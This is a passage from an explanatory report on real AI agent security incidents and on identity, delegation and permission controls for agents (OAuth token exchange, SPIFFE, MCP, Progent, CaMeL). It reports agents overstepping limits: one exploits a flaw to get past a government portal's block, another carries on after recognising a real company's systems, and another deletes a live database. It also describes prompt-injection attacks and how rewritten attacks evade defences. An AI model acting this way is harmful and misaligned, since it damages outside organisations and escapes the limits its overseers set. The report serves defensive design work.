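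Containment began 9 days after the break-in, 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after agents first got onto the internet through Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June monitoring showed what the agents were doing, but the people who read the alert let the agents continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in May.

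METR and Redwood did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, so outsiders rely heavily on OpenAI's account of both, including its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations. The Decoder says these should establish what safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes.

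### Three organisations reached from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a model got into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

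Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and reached the same company, whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public registry's security system removed it. The model had considered that it might be on the real internet, but concluded again that it was in a simulation. An internal test model broke into a third organisation and stopped by itself once it realised that the target was real.

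Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. None of them could have happened without the open network, and the open network might not have mattered if the models had known which systems were off limits. The operational explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

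The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July, so at least twelve weeks passed before anybody noticed. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected the intrusion.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching spending on medicine for an internal test and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents the government released on 23 November, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

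Anyone may use Australia's Medicare portal to look up aggregate figures. When the portal blocked access to certain information, an OpenAI agent exploited a flaw in the public interface to get past the block. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", though the government also described the intrusion as unacceptable.

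Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had never given the agent an account, so it had no credential to revoke and no sponsor to call. It relied on the portal's own security and on someone noticing unusual activity, but nobody did. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, during a review of its past runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing a mailbox meant for tips from the public, on 10 September. Staff at Services Australia saw the message after almost 36 hours, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

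OpenAI told ITPro it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said investigators would examine why government systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

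In September Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia is now considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents.

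### Causes compared

| Incident | Access held, and who granted it | Limit that was missing or failed | How people noticed | Time until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database, through the platform on which Lemkin built his application | The freeze existed only as an instruction | Lemkin found the data gone | Deletion was complete before he noticed |
| AWS, December 2025 | Live service, through an engineer's role | The role was too broad and nobody had to review the change | Amazon's reply does not say | Outage lasted 13 hours |
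| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Shared credential for a package store, from OpenAI; nothing from Hugging Face | Network isolation failed, and staff let a test continue after an alert | Hugging Face's detection system, then an alert at OpenAI | OpenAI began containment 9 days after the break-in |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Test machines, from Anthropic and Irregular; nothing from the three organisations | Internet access was left open and nobody monitored the runs live | Anthropic's later review | Tests stopped at least 12 weeks after the first incident |
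| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Web access for research, from OpenAI; no account on the portal | The portal had a flaw, and neither side noticed the intrusion | OpenAI's later review | Portal went offline after 88 days |

Narrower permissions in the affected system would have prevented the first two incidents. With read-only access, Replit's agent could not have deleted the database, and with a narrower role, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. In the break-ins, the most important permission was network access, which the agents' developers controlled. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no control over it.

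An accounts office could make the same mistake from the developer's side. It might restrict its invoice agent to drafting entries in the ledger but also give it a command line and open web access to look up suppliers. This would protect the ledger well but leave suppliers' websites exposed to the agent. The office should therefore count the networks an agent can reach among its permissions, even if the agent has no account on any system there.

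### How often does this happen?

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. The rates are so far apart partly because the institute counted unsanctioned actions, which don't always involve breaking into a system.

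Neither rate can be applied to normal deployment, because each depends on the test's tasks, the tools and network access provided, and the safeguards left in place. An invoice agent would differ in all of these, so its rate could be higher or lower. In their security tests, OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked the agents to break into something and had removed safeguards that their customers would normally have. The Medicare agent was not asked to break into anything, but it also ran without the usual safeguards.

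The deletions at Replit and AWS are closer to what most organisations should expect. They happened during ordinary work, with commercial products, and the agents did not have to break into anything.

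## How does an agent prove what it is and whom it acts for?

The coding agent in the AWS outage used an engineer's permissions, and OpenAI's test agents shared one credential for their package store. Such arrangements make it hard for the receiving system to determine which software is calling and on whose behalf. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, treats these as separate problems. The system has to authenticate the agent's software. It also has to authenticate the person and have evidence of delegation, meaning that the person authorized the agent to act for them within stated limits.

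Suppose Ruth, the accounts clerk, asks the invoice agent to clear this week's invoices, and the ledger receives a request to create a draft for £4,200. The ledger should be able to distinguish the office's agent from a copy running on somebody's laptop, and Ruth's request from that of a temporary worker who isn't allowed to enter invoices.

### Three ways to sign the agent in

| | Ruth's own login | The agent's own account | A token naming both |
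|---|---|---|---|
| What the ledger can record | Ruth created the draft | The agent created the draft | The agent created the draft for Ruth |
| What a thief gains | Everything Ruth can do, wherever her login works | Everything the agent can do for anyone | The listed actions, on one service, until the token expires |
| Whose work stops if staff block it | Ruth's as well as the agent's | The agent's, for everyone | The agent's, for Ruth |

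An agent that uses Ruth's login impersonates her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the internet standard RFC 8693, defines impersonation as having another party's rights and being indistinguishable from that party within some context. South reports that agents often work this way.

A separate account works well for ap-entry-01, which does the same job for the whole office every morning. It works less well for an agent with several users because, like an account shared by several bots, it ends up with too many permissions. For example, a temporary worker who can't open the contract store could ask the agent to read a contract aloud. The agent would be a confused deputy, and the contract store would have no record of who asked.

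If a token names both Ruth and the agent, the ledger can require each of them to have the necessary permission. The small loss in the table applies when a thief takes only the token, but a thief who takes over the agent could use every token the agent holds and request more.

Naming one person also works badly for an agent that serves a group. South describes a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a chat channel. It can read salaries because the officer can, so it may reveal them to colleagues who can't. No popular protocol covers agents that several people share.

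Some agents need no token because they operate a browser in which Ruth has already signed in. According to South, services can hardly distinguish such an agent's clicks from hers. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let the agent sign its web requests, but the signature would identify the platform that runs the agent without showing that Ruth had delegated anything.

### Which software is calling?

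A key stored in a configuration file works for anyone who copies the file. Workload identity avoids this problem by having the system that runs a program confirm the program's identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

An administrator first registers a name for the invoice agent and the conditions a program must meet to use it, such as the machine it runs on and the system account it uses. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from SPIRE without a password. SPIRE checks whether the machine and the running program meet those conditions. If they do, it issues a short-lived cryptographic document that contains the agent's name. The agent and the ledger can use these documents to authenticate each other, and SPIRE replaces them automatically before they expire.

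A copy of the agent on an employee's laptop would fail SPIRE's check. Someone who controlled the agent's real server might pass it. The real agent would also pass while following an instruction planted in an invoice, because SPIRE checks the program and its environment, not what the model does.

The method also depends on controlling the machines. A supplier cannot inspect the accounts office's servers, so it has little reason to trust the identities that the office's SPIRE installation issues unless the two have agreed on this beforehand. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, reports that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE in production within the company, together with OAuth and WIMSE, another set of workload identity standards. This is evidence that the standards work together, but not of how well they resist attack.

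### How Ruth delegates without sharing her password

OAuth is the usual standard for letting one application use another on a person's behalf, for example when a calendar service reads someone's flights from an airline's website. It separates four roles. Ruth is the resource owner, the agent's application is the client, and the ledger is the resource server. The fourth role is the authorisation server, which the office may already run for staff logins. It issues access tokens, which are time-limited digital passes that specify who may do what on which service.

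The agent's application sends Ruth's browser to the authorisation server. She signs in there, so the application never receives her password, and approves a list of permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the application exchanges the code for a token.

An attacker could intercept the code as it passes through the browser. To keep a stolen code from being used, the application generates a random secret at the start and sends the server only a hash of it. The server later exchanges the code for a token only if it receives the original secret. Most tokens lack this protection because they are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

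Ordinary OAuth identifies the application that requested a token, but that application may run many agents. Jones's token exchange can also identify the agent. The application sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which represents Ruth, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. The agent's SPIFFE document could serve as the actor token if the server accepts that format. The server validates both tokens and may then issue a new one that names Ruth and the agent. Ruth's token can also contain a `may_act` field, which names a party that may act for her, so that the server can refuse anyone else.

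### A token for the invoice agent

Here is what the new token might contain. The authorisation server signs the contents, so the ledger can detect any alteration.

```json
{
  "iss": "accounts-login",
  "aud": "ledger",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "client_id": "agent-platform",
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.draft",
  "exp": 1796634900
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
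| `iss`, issuer | The office's authorisation server issued the token. The ledger checks that it trusts this server. |
| `aud`, audience | The token is for the ledger, so the contract store should reject it. |
| `sub`, subject | The agent is acting on Ruth's behalf. |
| `act`, actor | The invoice agent is the party acting. The inner `sub` holds its name. |
| `client_id` | This application requested the token. Here it is a platform that runs several agents. |
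| `scope` | The agent may read invoices and create drafts, but not approve or pay them. |
| `exp`, expiry | The token stops working at 09:15 UTC on 7 December 2026. The number counts seconds from the start of 1970. |

If the agent tries to approve the £4,200 invoice, the ledger can reject the request because the scope doesn't include approval. If the agent creates a draft, the ledger can record both its name and Ruth's. Unlike a borrowed login, that record would show an investigator who later finds a false draft that the agent entered it while working for Ruth.

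A human reader may infer from the name "invoice-agent" that the acting party is software, but to the ledger it is only a label. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to classify the acting party, for instance as a person or a piece of software. South notes that some designs put the agent in `act` and others in a field called `azp`, so a ledger that reads only one could miss the agent.

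*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller design nine months before the OpenID paper. It is meant to let a service verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary sign-in. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and sets the delegation's scope and expiry.

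Ruth's signature would make a delegation harder to forge. With token exchange, the authorisation server issues the proof of delegation, so an intruder who controlled that server could fabricate one. To forge South and colleagues' delegation token, the intruder would also need Ruth's signing key. But every clerk would then need a signing key, and the office would have to protect them all.

South and colleagues list other drawbacks. Ruth might have to sign in separately for each service the agent uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The identity provider would also see which services her agent uses and could build a profile of her from that.

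### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the invoice agent asks a contract agent to find the agreed price. It gives the contract agent a token that names Ruth and the invoice agent, with a scope that covers only reading contracts. The contract agent sends this to the authorisation server as the subject token, adds its own actor token, and receives a token for the contract store:

```json
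{
  "iss": "accounts-login",
  "aud": "contract-store",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": {
    "sub": "contract-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "client_id": "agent-platform",
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "exp": 1796634300
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent now making the request, and the nested `act` identifies the agent that passed on the work. Ruth remains the subject. This token expires at 09:05, ten minutes before the first token.

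The chain can break in several places. If the contract agent leaves out its actor token, the exchange can only produce impersonation, and the contract store will receive a token that names only Ruth. If the contract agent ignores the token it received and signs in with its own account, the record will show neither Ruth nor the invoice agent. Even if both agents act correctly, Jones lets the authorisation server's policy determine whether to issue a token that names both.

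The agents might also communicate without tokens. An invoice agent could email its question to the contract agent, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board. The contract agent would then have only the sender's claim about whom the request came from.

Even when the chain is complete, Jones's standard requires the contract store to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. If the security team had barred the invoice agent from the contract store, the store could not enforce that ban on a request that arrived through the contract agent. The authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

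Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They say the standard lacks interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain of actors over successive exchanges. They define six profiles. Some reveal the whole chain, while others reveal only part of it or only the current actor. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, published an earlier version in April that would make the nested names authoritative under certain conditions.

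This proposal and McGuinness's are both individual Internet-Drafts, which the IETF allows to be cited only as work in progress. McGuinness's April draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and Prasad and colleagues' June draft on 17 December. An organisation that builds a chain of agents in late 2026 therefore has a settled standard for naming the acting party, but apparently none for checking the whole path.

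Token exchange also requires a call to the authorisation server at every step, which takes time. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the invoice agent could create a version of its own token with fewer permissions and pass it to the contract agent without contacting the server. These tokens resemble Hardy's capabilities, because holding one proves the right to use it. South adds that this approach makes access harder to withdraw, since the server may not know which copies exist.

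### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to data and software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, though this doesn't measure how many organisations use it. MCP's original design had no authentication.

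The current specification is dated 28 July 2026 and replaced one from November 2025. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog still listed it as the latest in mid-November. In MCP, the agent's application contains a client, which reaches each tool through a server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the client gets a token. The steps for the ledger would be as follows.

1. The client asks the ledger's MCP server for this week's invoices without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names the authorisation server it trusts.
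2. The client identifies itself to that authorisation server, preferably by giving a web address where the server can read a description of it.
3. The client opens Ruth's browser and names the ledger's MCP server as the place where it will use the token. Ruth signs in and approves read access.
4. The client checks that the reply came from the authorisation server it had chosen. It must do this whenever the reply includes the sender's identity.
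5. The client redeems the code for a token and repeats its request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it before it returns the invoices.
6. If the agent later tries to create a draft, the MCP server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask Ruth to approve it.

The fifth step prevents a common attack. Without it, a malicious supplier-lookup tool could take the token the agent presented and use it on the ledger. For the same reason, an MCP server must not pass the client's token on to the system behind it and has to obtain its own credential.

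That rule stops a token from being passed too far but doesn't determine what the new credential contains. If the MCP server signs in to the ledger with a general service account, the ledger will record neither Ruth nor the agent, even though the MCP server checked both Ruth's approval and the client's token. South found in 2025 that this onward connection often relied on custom code. The office could use token exchange for that connection to keep both names.

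MCP also identifies the agent less precisely than it identifies the user. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the web address in the second step identifies the client but doesn't authenticate it as a specific agent instance. If an application runs twenty invoice agents at once, the MCP server may be unable to distinguish them. This is still an improvement on the older, now deprecated method, which let any program register itself. South criticised that method for creating anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation.

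Buyers can't take MCP support as proof that a tool checks its callers, because authorisation is optional in the specification. Tools that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from that computer's settings, which could include a key with all of Ruth's rights.

Companies can now also set up access centrally. With a stable extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Ruth would find the approved tools connected when she first logged in, without having to approve each one. Because an administrator chose this access, it is weaker evidence that Ruth wanted the agent to use a particular tool.

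### Should an agent's identity outlive its task?

Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or depend on its task. In its reply, SpruceID, which sells digital credential technology, recommended a persistent identity tied to the organisation, with permissions that last for one task. Dissanayaka instead describes agents' identity itself as short-lived.

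Much of this disagreement disappears if the identifier, the credential and the permission have separate lifetimes. The name "invoice-agent" can last for years, so that auditors can compare the agent's work across quarters. Its credential, a SPIFFE document, might last an hour, and the permission Ruth delegates to it might last fifteen minutes. A separate number for each run would let an investigator identify which run made a mistake.

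Agents need a lasting identity for long tasks. South gives the example of an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. It can't depend on a manager's login session, which ends the same day. But a lasting identity is also more valuable to a thief, who could use it across several systems until someone noticed.

A sub-agent that exists for three minutes is a harder case. Giving each one an entry in the permanent registry would soon make the useful entries hard to find, but if sub-agents shared a name, it would be hard to tell which of them made an error. A reasonable compromise is to give each a temporary identifier that includes the parent's name, and to keep that identifier in the log after the sub-agent ends.

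### Should it name the model and version?

South argues that an agent's identity should include its model, version and capabilities, so that services can adjust access to the risk. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent signs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a file that includes a video assessment the agent can't process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its brief caveat. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

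Security is another reason, because a new model can be much easier to hijack than the one it replaces, as Mythos 5 was in the browser tests. A ledger that received the model's version could suspend the agent's right to edit supplier records when the model changed, until someone had tested the agent again.

It is hard to prove which version of a model an agent uses. SPIRE can check the program on the office's server, but if that program sends its questions to a model at another company, SPIRE can't check the model. The ledger would have to rely on what the office or the model's supplier declared. Publishing the version to every service would also help an attacker choose a method that works against it.

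The agent's version should at least be kept in a separate field from its identifier. If an update turned "invoice-agent-v4" into "invoice-agent-v5", administrators would have to grant every permission again, and they might well copy the old ones across without reviewing them. With a separate field, the agent keeps its name and history when the version changes, and the change can trigger a review.

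### Are the existing standards enough?

South concludes that they work well when one organisation controls the agent, the tools and the logins, and the user is present. They start to fail when an agent crosses into another organisation, keeps running for days after the user has left, works for several people, or recruits other agents. The accounts office is mostly in the first situation, at least until its agent has to sign in to a supplier's system.

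The paper describes four ways agent identity could develop. An organisation can add details about the agent to the service accounts it already uses, which South considers the most likely approach for companies in the near term. Or it can derive the agent's identity from a user's session, as in Ruth's token. Organisations can also agree to recognise one another's identities, or each agent can hold its own keys and prove its identity directly to anyone. South warns that if vendors each build their own system, an agent may need dozens of identities.

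*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for building a new identity system rather than extending existing ones. The system would combine identifiers that no central provider controls, signed credentials that an agent carries, a naming service for finding agents, and cryptographic proofs that reveal only the necessary facts. These could help where two organisations share no identity provider, but they would add little for an invoice agent and a ledger that already trust the same authorisation server. The office would also have more to maintain.

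SpruceID also favours credentials that agents carry, partly because it says OAuth delegation relies heavily on a person approving each interaction. That overstates the problem because, as Dissanayaka notes, OAuth captures consent once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls. SpruceID suggests that NIST build both kinds of system and compare their security, scalability and running costs. This suggestion is more useful, since the argument so far rests largely on designs.

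*Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a token can show that an agent may create invoices without showing how much of its limit it has already used. The proposed protocol checks each transaction against the same record of authority that governs the organisation's human delegates, deducts the amount from a total limit, and then issues a single-use credential. If an agent split a large invoice into smaller ones to avoid approval, the total limit could still stop it.

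### A valid token for an unwanted action

None of these mechanisms can show that the agent is doing what Ruth intended. If a prompt injection in an invoice makes the agent change a supplier's bank details, and its token permits such edits, the ledger will record that the agent made the change for Ruth. The record is accurate, but a manager could easily take it to mean that Ruth had asked for the change.

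Dissanayaka writes that OAuth shows the grant is valid but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it". Ruth gave her approval before the agent opened the invoice, so her approval can't cover what the agent decided after reading it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to narrow this gap for purchases by having the user sign the instruction itself. South describes two signed records, one of the user's request and one of the specific purchase. The user normally approves the purchase, but the agent can generate the second record if the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the first. This would work for "pay Northgate Paper £4,200 into the account ending 381", because a payment to any other account wouldn't match. "Clear this week's invoices" specifies no supplier, amount or account, so a fraudulent payment could match it as well as a genuine one.

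## How are an agent's permissions kept to its task?

An agent should be able to take an action only if the user could take it, the agent may take it, the current task calls for it, and the circumstances are right at that moment. As a formula, the system permits an action *a* if and only if

> *a* ∈ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* and *C*(*a*) is true

*U* is the set of actions available to the user, *A* the set available to the agent, and *T* the set the task needs. The symbol ∩ means the actions the sets share. *C* is a check on the context, such as whether someone has already paid the invoice.

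Suppose Omar, the payments manager, can pay up to £50,000, and the invoice agent can pay up to £5,000. Omar asks the agent to pay Northgate Paper's invoice for £4,200 into the account ending 381.

| Request | User | Agent | Task | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Northgate £4,200 into that account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Permit |
| Pay £4,800 to another supplier | Yes | Yes | No | – | Refuse |
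| Pay Northgate the same £4,200 an hour later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails: already paid | Refuse |
| Pay a £12,000 invoice, on Omar's instruction | Yes | No | Yes | – | Refuse |
| Pay Northgate £4,200 for a clerk with no payment right | No | Yes | Yes | – | Refuse |

If the two spending limits were the only controls, an attacker who hijacked the agent could send £5,000 to any account and do it again a minute later. The task's permissions allow only the £4,200 payment to Northgate, and the context check stops the agent from making it twice. The user's permissions protect against the confused deputy problem, as the last row shows.

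Each extra set in the formula can only reduce the actions the agent is allowed to take, so a mistake in any set can block legitimate work. Most organisations already have *U* in their systems' access lists, and they settle *A* when they approve the agent. But *T* is different for every request, so a person or a system has to work it out before the agent starts.

### Where each control sits

Roles, such as payments manager, and rules about attributes, such as the amount or the hour, suit *U* and *A*, which change slowly. Administrators set these roles and rules in the ledger or the identity system. Roles and rules are of little use for *T*, because one job involves many different tasks.

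*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares limiting an agent's permissions by role alone with also limiting them by task, using 600 tasks at a fictional company. Each task was labelled with the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15. Noyan's system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it, a small language model predicts from the task's description that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the combination. On 100 tasks held back for testing, role limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have had. Adding the task predictions raised this to 84.4 per cent.

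The system also withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 per cent of the tasks, above the 10 per cent limit that Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system. Wrongly withheld permissions count as a gain in the 84.4 per cent figure, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100 per cent.

The timing of permission checks also matters. If the system checks permissions only when the agent starts, Omar could lose his payment rights at noon and the agent would still be paying invoices for him at three. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses the old decisions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The Directorate recommends a central point that decides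 whether to allow each action. This check can run between the agent and its tools, where it can inspect the tool's name and the exact values, such as the account number, before the tool runs.

To limit permissions to one task, the check has to use that task's specific values. An OAuth scope for paying invoices would normally cover any invoice. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the user's specific request as the authorisation. The ledger would then permit only the requested payment to the named supplier, and the permission would end with the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity.

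*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which least privilege has to apply. For Omar's payment, the limits would cover which tools the agent can see, whether it needs the payment tool at this step, which account and amount it can enter, how much of Northgate's record it gets back, and what authority it can pass to a sub-agent.

A model can reveal any secret it can read, so a credential broker keeps keys where the model can't read them. In the *Caging the Agents* (2026) design, the broker is a separate program that runs beside each agent and holds the keys. The agent sends its request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The broker also limits how often the agent can call, which addresses it can reach and how much data it can send. As with a hardware key, an intruder can use the key through the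 broker but can't copy it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that gives an agent a narrow right to perform particular actions and doesn't let it pass that right on. The paper also sets out a plan for testing the prototype against prompt injection and tool misuse. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that software for building agents still handles secrets in ad hoc ways.

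A broker doesn't check whether a request is sensible. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation if it has permission. Replit's agent could have deleted Lemkin's database just as easily through a broker, unless the broker blocked delete commands.

An organisation can also split the work between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting, with strict controls on what passes between them. In the accounts office, one agent could read emails but not write to the ledger. A second could make payments but receive only a supplier number, an amount and a date from the first. This would stop instructions planted in an email from reaching the second agent, but it could still receive a false amount.

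Sandboxes and network rules limit which files, machines and addresses the agent's program can reach, whatever the model outputs. They are poor at detecting misuse of a channel they leave open. For example, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can send out confidential data in a plausible message.

Blocking an agent's direct routes out of its sandbox may not be enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a shared package service can make outside requests for sandboxed agents, as one did for OpenAI's test agents. Whoever writes the network rules therefore needs to know what each permitted service can connect to.

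### Progent: a rule for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that combines checks on every call with permissions for each task. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and the values the agent passes to them. In simplified form, the rule for Omar's request might be:

```
allow pay_invoice when
  supplier == "Northgate Paper" and
  amount == 4200 and
  account_ending == "381"
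```

Progent blocks a call if any rule forbids it or if no rule allows it. It checks calls with ordinary code, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal and can try another way to finish the task.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text, and can propose changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. If it would permit even one more call, it counts as an expansion and needs approval. For example, if Northgate's invoice refers to a contract that the agent isn't allowed to read, a change that lets the agent read it would need approval. A planted instruction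 could therefore trick the model into proposing a wider policy, but that policy would not take effect unless a person or an automatic setting approved it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies.

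| Set-up on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Progent, first policy never changes | 2.5% |
| Progent, automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| Progent, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In the third row, which is the main result, Shi and colleagues simulate a careless user who approves everything. Surprisingly, this was safer than never changing the policy, probably because most changes tighten the rules and only 6 per cent expand them. The zero in the last row assumes that the reviewer would refuse to add a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients, which real reviewers may not always do.

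On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent with GPT-4o, again with little change in task success. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine tools. Progent has fewer attacks to block when the model already resists them. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

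Progent can check only the calls that pass through it. Users can place it in front of an existing agent without changing the agent's code, but it then can't control built-in tools whose calls bypass it.

### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, is designed to keep untrusted text from influencing what the agent decides to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. CaMeL would handle Omar's request in four steps.

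1. A first model sees the request but not the invoice. It writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the values the plan asks for, such as the amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels and permits or refuses the call.

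A sentence hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the invoice. It can still change an extracted value, such as the account number. To prevent this, a policy could use the labels to refuse any payment to an account number that came from an invoice and not from Omar.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than several simpler defences on the AgentDojo benchmark, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of attacks against CaMeL on AgentDojo is close to zero.

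Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. They report that it completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. They compared CaMeL with their own extension of it, not with an undefended agent, so a weak planning model may account for many of the 22. The 26 blocks count more clearly against CaMeL, because every request was legitimate.

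Blocking actions based on where their values come from also stops some legitimate ones. A supplier who really has changed banks will probably announce it in an email or on an invoice, so a policy that refuses account numbers from those sources blocks the genuine change along with the fraud.

Both systems also assume that tools do what their descriptions say. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), most defences of this kind protect the way an agent puts together a call but make the same assumption about the tool. If the payment tool itself sent money to the wrong account, neither Progent nor CaMeL would catch it.

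### Do the results survive harder tests?

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so a defence can do well by blocking familiar wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each attack, using the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. It tested ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0 per cent of the rewritten ones succeed.

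Attacks worked much more often when the user told the agent to follow whatever it found, as in "do what Northgate's email asks", than when the user named the action, even if the agent had to look up the details. Omar's full instruction is safer than a vague one because it leaves an attacker less to exploit and gives the system more detail to use when writing a policy.

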